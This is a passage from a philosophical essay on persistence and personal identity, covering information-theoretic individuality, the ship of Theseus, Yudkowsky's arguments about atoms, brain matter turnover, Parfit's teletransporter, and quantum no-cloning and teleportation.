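Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, turn a similar idea into a formula. They propose that an individual is something that carries information from its own past into its future, and that it can do so to a greater or lesser degree. If Sₙ is the state of a system at step n, their basic measure is

A* = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ) = H(Sₙ₊₁) − H(Sₙ₊₁ | Sₙ).

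Here H is uncertainty in bits (a fair coin toss has one bit). A* is how much knowing the present state reduces uncertainty about the next one.

Suppose a system can be up or down and keeps its state at each step with probability 0.9. In the long run it is up half the time, so without further knowledge the uncertainty about its next state is one bit. For someone who knows its present state, the uncertainty is

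−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits,

and A* is therefore 0.53 bits.

Two further measures include the environment E. A = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ | Eₙ) is the information that the system's current state adds about its next state, given the environment's current state. nC = I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ | Sₙ) is the information that the environment's current state adds about the system's next state, given the system's current state. The table compares three systems in an environment that is randomly up or down at each step.

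| The system's next state | A* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as its present state, with probability 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Copied from the environment | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Up if system and environment match, otherwise down | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The system that copies its environment has no individuality. In the bottom row, neither the system nor the environment alone helps predict the next state, but together they determine it. Krakauer and colleagues call this colonial individuality, and think it suits microbes that depend on constant exchange with their surroundings.

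The formula does not determine where an individual ends. Thirty variables can be divided into a system and an environment in more than a billion ways, and adding variables to the system never lowers A* or A. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a penalty for size. The result also depends on which alternatives one considers. A pebble whose state could never have been different scores zero, even though it lasts very well, because there is no uncertainty to reduce.

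A system that scores high from one step to the next can also change completely in the long run. After ten steps, the first system in the table retains less than 0.01 bits of information about its starting state.

### Philosophers who deny that there are baseballs

Some philosophers think there are no pebbles or baseballs, only particles "arranged baseballwise". Peter van Inwagen makes an exception for living organisms and Trenton Merricks for persons, though other philosophers doubt that such exceptions are stable. Peter Unger, writing in 1979, made no exceptions. He reasoned that removing one atom from a stone always leaves a stone, yet removing all of them leaves none, so there can't have been a stone to begin with.

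Merricks's best-known argument concerns a baseball that breaks a window. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The atoms arranged baseballwise, acting together, cause the window to shatter.
2. The baseball, if there is one, does not contribute to this by making the atoms do what they do.
3. The shattering does not have two separate causes, each sufficient by itself.
4. So the baseball does not cause the shattering.
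5. The same is true of anything else a baseball might do, and a material object that causes nothing does not exist.

Orensanz (2023) explains in *Overdetermination and the Epistemic Argument* that Merricks has a second argument for people who reject the last step. Merricks uses it to try to show that we should at least suspend our belief in baseballs.

The main reply is that the third step is plausible only for independent causes. If two people throw stones that hit a window at the same instant, each hard enough to break it, that is a coincidence. But the baseball and its atoms arrive together because the atoms make up the baseball. Amie Thomasson argues in *Ordinary Objects* that the arguments against ordinary objects share a mistake. In her view, atoms arranged baseballwise are enough for there to be a baseball, just as a left glove and a matching right glove are enough for a pair. The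 pair does not warm anyone's hands a second time, but nobody concludes from this that pairs of gloves don't exist.

The ball and its atoms can be different causes without competing, just as a crowd and its members can both block a street. Merricks can therefore insist that the ball and its atoms are different things, since the ball would survive losing an atom and that collection of atoms would not, but this difference alone doesn't make them competing causes.

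The argument also counts against atoms. Halady (2019) notes that Merricks does not say which particles are the most elementary. An atom does nothing that its electrons and nucleus do not do together, and if particles are excitations of fields, they do nothing that the fields do not do. Anyone who rejects baseballs as redundant should then reject electrons too, and if there is no most basic level, nothing would be left to break the window. A defender of Merricks could consistently accept only the fields and say that they vary baseballwise, but this view predicts the same broken window, and it makes the dispute look more like one about when to use the word "exists".

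### The ship of Theseus

Even if patterns are real, it can be unclear which later thing continues a given one. According to Plutarch, the Athenians preserved Theseus's ship by replacing its planks as they decayed, and philosophers argued over whether it remained the same ship. Thomas Hobbes added that someone might collect the old planks and reassemble them in their original order. Two ships would then have a claim to be the original, but because identity is transitive, two different ships cannot both be it.

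A believer in haecceities can say that one of the two ships has the original ship's haecceity, though nobody could discover which. A perdurantist can say that there were two ships all along, which shared their early temporal parts. Doubrovinski describes the case as a fission, with no further fact about which ship is the original. Before the repairs, a change to the ship can leave traces in both later ships. Afterwards, a change to a stored plank affects only the reassembled ship, and a change to the hull affects only the repaired one. The moment of division depends on how much change one allows per step, but it is well defined once that limit is set.

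People who need to decide which object is the original do so according to the kind of thing it is and their purpose. A port authority will probably keep the repaired ship on its register because it has had the same owner and crew throughout. A museum that wants wood Theseus touched will buy the reassembled one. Few people would accept a statue as the original after sculptors had replaced all its marble, but an orchestra can remain the same orchestra after all its players change. Dennett's test doesn't settle which ship is the original, because the more useful record depends on the prediction: the repair log is better for predicting whether a ship will leak, and the history of the planks for predicting the age of its wood.

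Whether an object remains the same object can be a matter of degree. Suppose a ship has 100 planks and the crew replaces one original plank a month. After 88 months, 12 original planks remain, and most people would still call it the same ship. If a storm destroyed 88 planks in one night and a shipwright rebuilt the ship around the other 12, fewer people would. Physics provides no cutoff for the number of planks or the pace of replacement.

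The ships themselves still don't depend on anyone's purposes. There are settled facts about how many ships are in the harbor, where each one is and where its planks came from. The only open question is how to apply the words "the same ship", as in the earlier example of the club that changes its rules, members and premises.

### Not fundamental, but real

Something can be real without being fundamental. It is not fundamental if a complete description of the world in its most basic terms could leave it out. Temperature is not fundamental, since no single atom has one and a list of every atom's position and momentum need not mention it. But tea still cools, and *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence* (2022) uses temperature as an example of a pattern that is real because it is useful in explanations.

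Like temperatures, lasting objects such as pebbles can exist even if the laws of physics can do without them. Someone who left the pebble out of their account would still have to explain why millions of scattered photons all carry the same information about one location, and why the locations at successive moments form a continuous path. Merricks could try to explain this by particles arranged pebblewise, but that arrangement would have to last.

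By this standard, the case that the pebble persists is stronger than the case that many of its electrons do. The pebble's path connects Monday's pebble to Friday's, but there may be no fact about which electron on Monday is which on Friday.

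## Whether a person can consist of particular atoms

A pebble can last even if many of its electrons have no history of their own, and presumably a human body can too. Many people still feel that they consist of particular atoms, and that an exact replica built from other atoms would therefore be somebody else. Yudkowsky recalls that members of the Extropians mailing list, an early online forum for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology, argued about such replicas at least once a year from 1996 on. He tried to settle the matter with physics in *Identity Isn't In Specific Atoms*.

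Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine that two helium-4 atoms in a balloon trade places by teleportation. He thinks this changes nothing, whereas someone who pictures atoms as tiny billiard balls will think something has changed, even though the balloon looks the same. Yudkowsky's argument has three steps.

1. Exchanging two atoms of one kind produces the very same configuration, and not merely a similar one.
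2. So atoms have no individual identities, and "this atom, rather than another of its kind" names nothing.
3. So nobody is the same person as before by virtue of consisting of the same atoms.

His guide to the series, *Quantum Mechanics and Personal Identity*, makes the stronger claim that experiments have ruled out atoms with individual identities on any sensible reading of quantum theory. A theory that bases personal identity on particular atoms would then be like one based on phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off.

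### A swap that nobody could notice

Yudkowsky also has an argument that would work even if atoms were distinct objects, like billiard balls. It grew out of his case against philosophical zombies, which are beings physically identical to people but without consciousness. It rests on the principle that you ought to notice an enormous change in your consciousness and be able to say so.

Yudkowsky applies this to a "Soul Swap World", which is physically identical to ours except that every five minutes each stream of consciousness jumps to another brain. Nobody there ever mentions the jumps, because their lips would then have to move differently from ours. He thinks the description is meaningless. Something physical makes people say that their consciousness continues through time. If "my continuing consciousness" refers to whatever makes them say so, it has not moved, because every physical cause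 is still where it was.

The same reasoning applies to atoms. If someone swapped an atom in your brain for a similar one outside it, disturbing the brain less than its own heat does, whatever produces your reports would work as before. Yudkowsky compares this to flicking a disconnected light switch. The moving switch has a tiny gravitational effect on your brain, but nobody expects it to turn you into someone else.

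As a reader noted in a comment on the essay, the idea of swapping souls goes back to John Locke. In a chapter added to the second edition of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694, Locke argued that being the same person depends on having the same consciousness, whatever substance has it. On this view, if your little finger were cut off and your consciousness went with it, the finger would be you. Locke thought that a person's consciousness might pass from one substance to another, whereas Yudkowsky denies that there is any hidden substance to change. Locke also believed that particles have identities, because he could not conceive of two things of the same kind being in the same place at the same time. Bosons break that rule, but his view of persons did not depend on it.

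Several readers objected that a change can be real even if nobody notices it. If kidnappers put your brain in a vat tonight and fed it experiences that followed seamlessly from today's, you would notice nothing unusual, yet something would have happened to you. This is a good reason not to rely on what people notice, but moving a brain into a vat is a physical change, and the Soul Swap World is physically identical to ours.

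Another reader questioned the assumption that words refer to whatever causes us to say them. People talk about next year's eclipse, which cannot have caused them to talk about it. "The same person" might likewise refer to a relation that plays no part in causing us to say it.

The difference between feeling continuous and being continuous is a bigger problem for the argument. If a thief replaces a painting overnight with a perfect copy, visitors will wrongly say that it is the painting they saw last week, because the same light reaches their eyes. Yudkowsky can reply that the theft left traces, such as the original in the thief's attic, while a swap of souls leaves none. His argument is therefore strong against souls and bare tags, which by definition affect nothing. It is much weaker against the view that a person's identity depends on physical history, because a history can be real without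 showing in what the person now reports.

A thought experiment by the philosopher Zuboff (1990) tests what people believe about ordinary matter. A mad researcher has two matching brains at opposite ends of a table and instantly exchanges a quarter of one for the corresponding quarter of the other, so that neither brain's activity changes. Zuboff finds it natural to think that both subjects stay who and where they were, which seems right. Suppose the researcher then exchanges the other three quarters. If no single exchange moves anybody, both subjects are still at their own ends of the table, although all their original matter is at the opposite ends. Yet the researcher could have reached the same final arrangement by carrying the two whole brains across, and most people would then say that the subjects had moved. So even in a classical world, the final position of the matter does not determine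 where a person is, which seems to depend also on how the matter got there.

### Picking out an atom in a brain

The first step of the quantum argument is true only of exact permutations, a narrower class of swaps than the balloon example suggests. Two helium atoms that trade places may keep their own speeds and directions. If one was moving toward the neck of the balloon and the other away from it, the gas is now in a different state and will behave differently afterward. For nothing to change, the atoms must also trade their motions and internal states, which leaves only an exchange of labels. Actual replacement of atoms in a body is never this exact, and can leave a carbon-13 nucleus where there was a carbon-12 nucleus.

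The second step draws a larger conclusion than the first supports. A reader called Wiseman asked whether each particle's relations to everything else make it unique. Yudkowsky answered that physics contains only one distribution of amplitude, for the whole universe, and that we divide it into nearly independent parts for convenience in calculation. Wiseman replied that the one distribution still contains differences, which the laws track, and asked why that should not count as identity.

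Wiseman's reply resembles the approach of picking out particles by their states instead of by labels. Dieks takes this approach, and Caulton develops it in *Qualitative Individuation in permutation-invariant quantum mechanics* (2014). On this approach, "the carbon nucleus at this point in this strand of DNA" names something, even though "carbon nucleus number 7" does not.

Yudkowsky calls a person "a factored subspace" of the universal distribution, meaning a part that one can treat almost separately from the rest. If that is enough for a person to exist, he can't easily deny that a carbon nucleus, which is often far better isolated, exists too.

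A rough estimate shows how well isolated it can be. Neighboring carbon nuclei in DNA are about d = 0.15 nanometers apart, and each vibrates over a distance of about σ = 0.005 nanometers. If their wave functions are bell-shaped, the overlap between them is

exp(−d²/8σ²) ≈ 10⁻⁴⁹.

This is vastly smaller than the overlap between the electrons of two hydrogen atoms a nanometer apart. Each nucleus has its own history for as long as it stays bound in place, by the same standard physicists use to follow an electron through a bubble chamber.

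Neighboring atoms, however, share some of their electrons in chemical bonds, so the question Lowe asked about helium arises in every molecule of the brain. But the nuclei contain more than 99.9 percent of the mass. One critic of the essay took it to imply that a proton in one of your cells now is no more the proton that was there a millisecond ago than it is any other proton in the universe. That would be odd, and the physics does not require it for a firmly bound nucleus.

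### The exchange with Mitchell Porter

The second step also depends on how one interprets quantum theory, since in Bohmian mechanics every particle has a continuous path. Mitchell Porter, a frequent critic of Yudkowsky's physics on the forum LessWrong, argued more generally that a person might persist through continuity of substance. He was commenting on rwallace's *The I-Less Eye* (2010), an essay about copied minds. Another user, komponisto, replied that Yudkowsky had shown this to be impossible.

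Porter began with the direct and crossed histories whose amplitudes physicists combine when two particles meet. Within each history, each particle keeps its identity throughout. If only one history happens, there is a fact about which particle went where, although nobody can know it. If both happen, as in the many-worlds interpretation, each outgoing particle gets amplitude from both incoming ones and is not the only continuation of either. But the entangled pair still persists as a whole, and a person's matter might also persist as such wholes rather than as single particles.

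Komponisto objected that everything is entangled with everything else, so only the universe as a whole would last. Komponisto added that a sufficiently clever person can reconcile quantum mechanics with any picture of the world, much as astronomers once used epicycles to save their theory. Porter replied that many-worlds theorists must also divide the universal wave function into worlds. If there is a natural way to do that, the resulting parts are candidates for lasting things.

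In the end komponisto withdrew the objection, having confused "identity of substance", which Yudkowsky argues against, with "continuity of substance", which he does not. But komponisto still thought Porter's view less plausible than one on which people survive teleportation.

Porter's proposal about single histories is weaker than the one about pairs, because the first needs something like Bohm's wave to account for interference. The proposal about pairs doesn't require hidden paths, and it resembles what Goyal and Bigaj say about collisions, that the whole system has a more secure identity than its parts.

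Some of the other objections posted under Yudkowsky's essay were less successful. One reader argued that quantum theory conflicts with general relativity, so at least one of them is false and nobody should base a philosophical conclusion on either. Others replied that any successor theory must reproduce the results physicists have already tested, and that nobody had given a reason why gravity should change how identical particles behave. Another reader suspected that indistinguishability comes from treating arrangements of particles, rather than fields, as fundamental. That may be true, but it would hardly support the view that a person consists of particular atoms, because a description in terms of fields has no labelled atoms.

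### A living body without tagged atoms

Even if no atom had a history, the third step would refute only a view that few philosophers hold. Those who tie a person's identity to the body usually mean a living animal, which replaces its matter by eating. Locke gave this account of what he called the same "man", as distinct from the same person. A man lasts because a single life continues in an organized body, through "constantly fleeting particles of matter", so he need not keep the same particles.

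Such a view can do without tags altogether. It needs a body at each moment, an unbroken path from one place to the next, and processes such as breathing and circulation that keep causing their own continuation. Decoherence supplies the path, as it does for a pebble. A reader of *Quantum Mechanics and Personal Identity* pointed out that science does not rule out a theory on which a person's location must change continuously. On that theory, a duplicate that appeared on Mars would not be you if you had started on Earth. (The reader did not endorse the theory, and thought that where to draw the boundaries of the self is a choice.)

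Yudkowsky concludes that a person's life has "continuity of information, but not equality of parts", and tells readers to look for continuity in the regularity of physical law. But metabolism follows physical law as much as memory does. Denying that a person consists of particular atoms does not favor continuity of information over continuity of biological life, or the reverse, so his preference for information needs a separate argument.

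### How fast a brain leaves its old state

Yudkowsky has another reason to think that people share no parts with their earlier selves. Every thought, memory and glance changes the brain, and he argues that within a second its quantum state no longer overlaps with what it was. He then shortens the time to less than a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second), then to less than light takes to cross a neutron, and finally to less than the Planck time, "if that turns out to make physical sense". The Planck time is about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, the scale at which physicists expect current theories of space and time to fail. *Timeless Identity* repeats the claim.

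Quantum theory limits how fast this can happen. In 1945 Leonid Mandelstam and Igor Tamm showed that an isolated system needs at least

t = πħ / (2ΔE)

to reach a state that does not overlap its original one, where ΔE is the spread in its energy. A state with an exactly definite energy never changes in any observable way. Change requires a combination of different energies, whose amplitudes turn at different rates, and a larger spread lets them fall out of step sooner.

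For a brain, one can estimate ΔE from the natural fluctuations of its heat:

ΔE = √(kT²C).

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, T is body temperature (about 310 kelvin), and C is the heat capacity. A 1.4-kilogram brain that stores heat almost as well as water has a C of about 5,000 joules per kelvin. This gives a ΔE of about 10⁻⁷ joules and a minimum time of about 2 × 10⁻²⁷ seconds.

| Interval | Seconds |
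|---|---|
| Light crosses a neutron | 6 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Shortest time for a brain to reach a state with no overlap (estimate) | 2 × 10⁻²⁷ |
| Planck time | 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

The claim about the neutron is therefore possible, but the claim about the Planck time is wrong by a factor of more than 10¹⁶. For the brain to change that quickly, its energy would have to be uncertain by about three billion joules, roughly what 700 kilograms of TNT releases.

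This is only an estimate, because it treats the brain as isolated and assumes that the whole thermal spread belongs to a quantum superposition. A brain in perfect thermal equilibrium would have the same spread, but its state would never change, so the actual time could be longer. This does little to weaken Yudkowsky's main point, because brains do change extremely fast. If remaining the same person required staying in exactly the same state, no one would persist for even the length of a heartbeat.

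It is much less clear that a changed state means changed parts. Flipping the spin of a single nucleus reduces the overlap between the whole brain's earlier and later states to zero, even if nothing else changes. Small changes also accumulate. A brain has roughly 10²⁶ atoms. If the atoms were independent and each one's state still overlapped its earlier state by 0.999999, the overlap for the whole brain would be 0.999999 raised to the power 10²⁶, which is effectively zero, although no atom would have changed noticeably.

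The result also depends heavily on size, because ΔE grows with the square root of the number of particles. The same calculation for the Sun gives a minimum time below the Planck time, but nobody would infer that the Sun retains its parts less well than a brain does. Yudkowsky's claim of "zero overlap with the fundamental constituents" of one's earlier self, like his argument from timeless physics, depends on treating whole configurations as the constituents.

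### What a body keeps

Whether people keep their matter is a question for biology, and Yudkowsky mentions the popular figure that the body's atoms turn over in seven years on average. He considers the point moot because he thinks physics leaves no distinction between old atoms and new ones. But researchers can describe turnover without following individual atoms, by measuring how much matter enters and leaves the body and labelling some of it with an isotope, whose atoms are of a different kind from the ordinary ones.

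Most of the brain is water, which the body replaces quickly. Its solid parts last only a little longer. Labukt (2025), in *A Philosophical Metabolism Problem*, cites a study of living human brains in which about 0.15 percent of the protein was replaced every hour. At that rate, half the protein is replaced in about 20 days. If every protein were replaced at this average rate, only about three in a million of the original proteins would remain after a year, but some last much longer. Brain fats generally last somewhat longer than proteins.

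Some of the brain's matter does stay for life, and researchers were able to show this because of nuclear bomb tests. The tests greatly increased the carbon-14 in the air, and the level fell steadily after 1963. Plants take up the carbon, people eat the plants, and a dividing cell builds the carbon into its new DNA. The proportion of carbon-14 in a cell's DNA therefore indicates the year in which the cell formed. In *Retrospective birth dating of cells in humans*, Spalding, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2005) used this method on the cortex of adult brains and found that the neurons at the back of the cortex were as old as the person, while other kinds of cell had been replaced.

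An old cell might still have new atoms if it constantly repaired its DNA with fresh carbon. People born before 1955 provide a test because their neurons formed before most of the carbon-14 from nuclear bomb tests arrived. According to the review *Radiocarbon Tracers in Toxicology and Medicine*, their neurons' DNA lacks this carbon-14, so repair must add very little carbon. The carbon in that DNA has been there since around their birth.

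The hippocampus, a region important for memory, is a partial exception. A later study led by Spalding, which *Humanised Environmental Enrichment* summarizes, found that the brain keeps renewing a group that makes up about 35 percent of hippocampal neurons. It replaces 1.75 percent of this group each year, adding about 700 new neurons a day. Outside the brain, the clearest case of permanence is the lens of the eye. In *Radiocarbon Dating of the Human Eye Lens Crystallines*, Lynnerup, Kjeldsen and colleagues (2008) found that the lens contains proteins whose carbon is never replaced.

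| Material | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| Average brain protein | Half is gone in about 20 days |
| Fat stored in fat cells | About 1.5 years |
| Fat cells | About 10 years |
| Renewing neurons of the hippocampus | Half are gone in about 7 years |
| Carbon in the DNA of cortical neurons | A lifetime |
| Carbon in lens proteins | A lifetime |

The popular figure is therefore too slow for most of the brain and far too fast for a small part of it, the DNA in neurons. A brain has about 86 billion neurons, each containing 6.5 trillionths of a gram of DNA, for a total of roughly half a gram. Someone could base personal identity on the atoms retained in that half gram, but it would be a strange choice, because the DNA in a neuron has almost the same sequence as the DNA in a liver cell or in an identical twin.

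These measurements are a stronger objection to the same-atoms view than quantum theory is. Anyone who believes they have survived the past year must accept, whether or not they know any quantum theory, that a person can survive losing nearly all of their brain's protein and water.

### A faster metabolism

Labukt is one of the few philosophers to draw the opposite lesson, that losing our matter is bad for us. He leaves open whether a person ceases to exist as their matter is replaced, but he claims that you have less selfish reason to care about your future as less of your present matter remains. That reason would weaken greatly within months and almost vanish within years, so saving for your own old age would be more like saving for a stranger's.

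He starts from the judgment that you have no selfish reason to care about a replica made of new matter. He then argues that it would be no better if someone replaced all, or nearly all, of your molecules one at a time within a tenth of a second. Finally, he argues that replacing them slowly would not help, which would make ordinary metabolism as bad as the rapid replacement.

One can test the last step by imagining a faster metabolism. A LessWrong post from April 2026 uses a drug that speeds metabolism up, and Labukt uses an infection with no symptoms except hunger. In one version of the infection, the half-life of your brain's molecules drops to 10 days and stays there for 20 days. In the other, it drops to 2 days and stays there for 4 days. Either way, two half-lives pass and a quarter of the original molecules remain. Labukt sees no reason to hope for the slower version, and that seems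 right.

But the example can also support the opposite conclusion. Most people are sure they have reason to care about themselves next year, despite their metabolism. If speed doesn't matter, they should conclude that the rapid replacement is harmless too. Labukt admits that his conclusion is hard to accept, and argues only that we should take it seriously. Jeff McMahan avoids both conclusions by holding that speed does matter, and that for some range of speeds there is no fact about whether concern for one's future is reasonable. Labukt replies that no part of the scale of speeds looks special enough to contain such a range.

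A defender of bodily continuity can explain the infection without saying that speed matters in itself. In both versions a living brain keeps working while each new protein takes over the function of an old one, whereas in replication one brain stops and another starts. Labukt doubts that this difference is deep, because one can replace a body in larger and larger pieces until the process amounts to replication. That makes continuity a matter of degree, as it was for the ship of Theseus, but it doesn't show that replacing a body protein by protein is like replicating it.

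Quantum theory cannot refute Labukt's view, because he can state it in terms of how much matter flows in and out, without identifying individual atoms. The classical argument does count against his view, since replacing a protein with one that works exactly the same way doesn't change how the brain works. Yudkowsky's two arguments together establish that an atom contributes to a person only through its kind, its state and what it does. Someone who thinks an exact replica would not be you therefore cannot appeal to a hidden difference in its atoms, but can still appeal to how the replica came to exist.

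## Whether a perfect copy is the same person

A river is not made of any particular water, because new water keeps flowing through it, but nobody concludes that an exactly similar river on another planet would be the same river. Likewise, even if a person is not made of any particular atoms, an exact copy might still be somebody else. Concluding that the copy is you also requires the pattern view, which holds that a person survives wherever the right organization of mind continues, whatever it is made of and however it got there.

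Physics alone does not establish that a perfect copy of a person is the same person. *Algorithmic Idealism II* (2025) compares the indistinguishability of electrons with a thought experiment about copying people, and takes both to suggest that identity depends on patterns of information. An earlier paper in the series, *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024), makes a more careful claim. Its theory gives the same predictions of future experience for every physical duplicate of a present self, but the paper denies that having the same information makes two people numerically identical. Establishing that they are would require an additional theory of personal identity.

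### What a person needs in order to survive

Most philosophers who write about personal identity think that survival consists in some kind of psychological continuity. This view descends from Locke's, but memory alone is not enough, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* explains. Suppose an old woman remembers being a lawyer, and the lawyer remembered paying a library fine as a student, but the old woman has forgotten the fine. If remembering someone's experiences made you that person, the old woman would be the lawyer and the lawyer would be the student, yet the old woman would not be the student. That is impossible, because identity is transitive. Later versions rely on chains of causes instead. Your beliefs, habits and plans today depend largely on yesterday's, which depended on those of the day before, and so on back to times you have forgotten.

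Animalists hold that each of us is a living organism and exists for as long as that organism does. On this view, you were once an embryo with no mind, and if a surgeon moved your brain into another body, you would stay behind without a brain. Other philosophers think that identity is a further fact beyond physical and psychological continuity. Some of them believe in souls, while Merricks holds only that both kinds of continuity are evidence of identity but do not always guarantee it.

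| Account | What survival requires | Must particles keep their identity? | Would an exact replica be you? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity | A chain of mental states, each depending on earlier ones | No | Yes, if any reliable cause will do; no, if your brain must be the cause |
| Living animal | One continuing organism | No | No |
| Further fact | Something beyond both continuities | No | Physics cannot tell |

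So the loss of identity in electrons does not favor any of these accounts.

### The teletransporter

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines going to Mars by teletransporter. He presses a button and loses consciousness. A scanner on Earth records the exact state of every cell in his body while destroying it, and sends the information to Mars by radio. A machine there uses new matter to build a brain and body exactly like his. About an hour after he pressed the button, someone wakes up on Mars with his memories, his character and the cut he got while shaving that morning. Some people think he has traveled at the speed of light, while others think he has died and a replica has taken his place.

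Several years later he presses the button again and nothing seems to happen. An attendant explains that a new scanner records his body without destroying it, but it has damaged his heart. He will die within days, while his replica on Mars can expect to live another forty years. The two can talk by video, but if he pinches himself, the replica feels nothing. Parfit calls this the Branch-Line Case.

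The man who pressed the button (A) cannot be both the man on Earth (E) and the man on Mars (M). If he were, E and M would be the same person, but E will soon die and M will not. E has the stronger claim to be A, since his brain and body never stopped working. Yet M has the same memories, and got them in the same way, as the man who woke up on Mars after the earlier trips. If M is not A, it is harder to maintain that those trips were a way of traveling.

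Suppose instead that surgeons divide your brain and transplant each half into a separate body, and both recipients wake up with your memories and character. Doctors sometimes remove half of a brain to treat severe epilepsy, and the patient survives. So if the surgeons transplanted one half and destroyed the other, you would presumably survive too. But if both transplants succeed, neither recipient is the original, so neither has the better claim to be you, and you can't be both. Many philosophers conclude that you are neither, because psychological continuity preserves identity only when it does not branch. On this view, a patient who wanted to survive would have a reason to ask the surgeons to transplant only one half.

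### Whether identity is what matters

Parfit agrees that you would be neither recipient, but denies that this would be anything like death. He argues that what you have reason to want is for someone in the future to be psychologically continuous with you, and division produces two such people. Identity usually accompanies this continuity, which is why people mistake identity for what matters.

In a later essay, *The Unimportance of Identity* (1995), Parfit imagines surgeons replacing some percentage of his cells with exact duplicates in a single operation. At zero percent he survives. At 100 percent the operation amounts to teletransportation. If the replica would not be him, then somewhere in between, a few extra cells must determine whether he survives. No experiment could find that point, since whoever woke up would claim to be Parfit in every case. To answer the reply that he survives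 at every percentage, Parfit imagines a second series in which the new cells match those of the actress Greta Garbo, so that the person who wakes up resembles her more as the percentage rises. At 100 percent, that person is plainly not him.

He concludes that, unless there are souls, the question "Will that person be me?" has no answer in the middle of the series. Someone who knows which cells the surgeons replaced, and what the patient will remember, knows everything that will happen. Whether the resulting person is the same person is then a question about words, like whether an audio system with half its components replaced is still the same system.

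Parfit also argues more generally that if identity just consists in certain other facts, only those other facts can matter in themselves. The philosopher Mark Johnston objects that by this reasoning nothing matters, because everything consists in facts about particles, and no fact about a particle matters in itself. Parfit replies that he means a closer relation. Anyone who knew all the continuities and understood the word "person" could work out who was who, but nobody could work out the facts about a person from the motions of particles and a knowledge of English. This answers Johnston's objection, but the division case is still the better argument for Parfit's conclusion, because it does not depend on a general principle about which facts can matter.

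Parfit (1987) thinks that even E, the man on Earth with the damaged heart, has a prospect about as good as ordinary survival. This is the hardest part of his conclusion to accept, because M inherits nothing that E thinks or does after the scan. If one accepts the rest of the argument, E is like someone about to lose all memory of the past few days, which is unpleasant but much better than dying.

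### Two ways to keep identity

Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that a later person is you if that person continues you closely enough, and more closely than anyone else does. In the Branch-Line Case, that person is E, the original on Earth. If the scanner destroys the original, that person may be M, the replica on Mars. If two continuers tie, as when a brain is divided, neither is you. On this view, whether the man on Mars is Parfit depends on whether the scanner on Earth destroys the original, even though nothing on Mars differs between the two cases.

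Slors (2004), in *The Closest Continuer View Revisited*, argues that Nozick's view is a metaphysical theory and does not reduce "person" to a merely practical notion. On this theory, identity depends partly on facts outside the person. Such dependence is common elsewhere. For example, whether someone is the heir to a throne can depend on a birth in another country. It is much odder when the question is whether the person who wakes up existed yesterday.

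David Lewis accepted that identity matters but denied that division threatens it. On his view, there were two persons all along, and they shared their stages before the operation, as the two highways share the Golden Gate Bridge. One person contains stages S and L, and the other contains S and R, where S is before the operation and L and R are after it. *Personal Identity and Uncertainty in the Everett Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2022) explains how this avoids the contradiction. Lewis calls two stages I-related if some person contains both. S is I-related to both L and R, but L is not I-related to R, so this relation is not transitive. Identity is still transitive, because the two persons are never identical.

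Lewis's solution is consistent, but it requires persons to have temporal parts. It also makes the number of people in a hospital bed tonight depend on what surgeons do tomorrow. Someone who already believes that a replica continues a person can use the solution to say so without contradiction, but it does not establish that the belief is true.

### Electrons and persons

The electrons in a helium atom are indistinguishable, but there are still two of them. Being indistinguishable doesn't make two particles one, so the analogy with particles doesn't show that a perfect copy of a person is the same person as the original.

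Suppose a machine copies you while you sleep and leaves the copy in the next room. Permutation symmetry rules out any difference between you and the copy that lies only in how your particles are labeled. But there are still two bodies, with twice the mass of one, and each has its own location and path through time. If your wall is red and the copy's is blue, the two of you will have different memories within seconds of waking up.

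Even if you and your copy woke in matching rooms, there would be a difference between you that neither could detect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a machine with an "in" box and an "out" box, in which the original and the duplicate wake up with the same apparent memories. Each thinks, for the same reasons, "I am the one who stepped in." Only one is right, and neither can tell which from the inside, but technicians who watched the boxes know. They can follow each sleeping body because decoherence gives it a path of its own, whereas colliding electrons have no separate paths to follow.

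### Copying and teleporting a quantum state

In an argument about perfect copies, it also matters whether a perfect copy is possible. *Philosophical Aspects of Quantum Information Theory* credits Dieks, and William Wootters and Zurek, with proving in 1982 that no device can copy an unknown quantum state exactly. The proof of this no-cloning theorem is short. Write |0⟩ and |1⟩ for the two basic states of a qubit, and suppose that a machine copies each of them onto a blank qubit:

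|0⟩|blank⟩ → |0⟩|0⟩  and  |1⟩|blank⟩ → |1⟩|1⟩.

Quantum dynamics is linear, which means that the machine must act on each part of a superposition as it would on that part alone. If someone feeds it a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, the output is therefore

a|0⟩|0⟩ + b|1⟩|1⟩.

Two genuine copies would instead be in the state

(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩)(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩) = a²|0⟩|0⟩ + ab|0⟩|1⟩ + ab|1⟩|0⟩ + b²|1⟩|1⟩.

The machine's output matches a pair of genuine copies only if a or b is zero. If both are 1/√2, measuring genuine copies would give each of the four combinations of 0 and 1 a quarter of the time, but the machine's two qubits always match.

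The no-cloning theorem applies to arbitrary unknown states. Someone who knows how to prepare a state can prepare it again, and *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation* (2025) notes that a qubit known to be either |0⟩ or |1⟩ is easy to copy. The same textbook points out that probabilities obey a similar rule, since no procedure can turn one toss of a coin with an unknown bias into two independent tosses. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) finds the classical rule less important because one can look at the coin and copy the result. Looking at a qubit generally destroys the amplitudes one wanted to copy.

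Quantum teleportation, which Charles Bennett and colleagues proposed in 1993, moves an unknown state without copying it.

1. Alice on Earth and Bob on Mars each hold one of two entangled qubits, whose joint state is (|0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/√2.
2. Alice makes a joint measurement on her half of the pair and the qubit she wants to send. It has four possible results, each with probability 1/4 whatever a and b are, so she learns nothing about them.
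3. She sends Bob the result by radio, which takes two ordinary bits.
4. Bob applies one of four fixed operations to his qubit, depending on the result. His qubit is then in the state a|0⟩ + b|1⟩.

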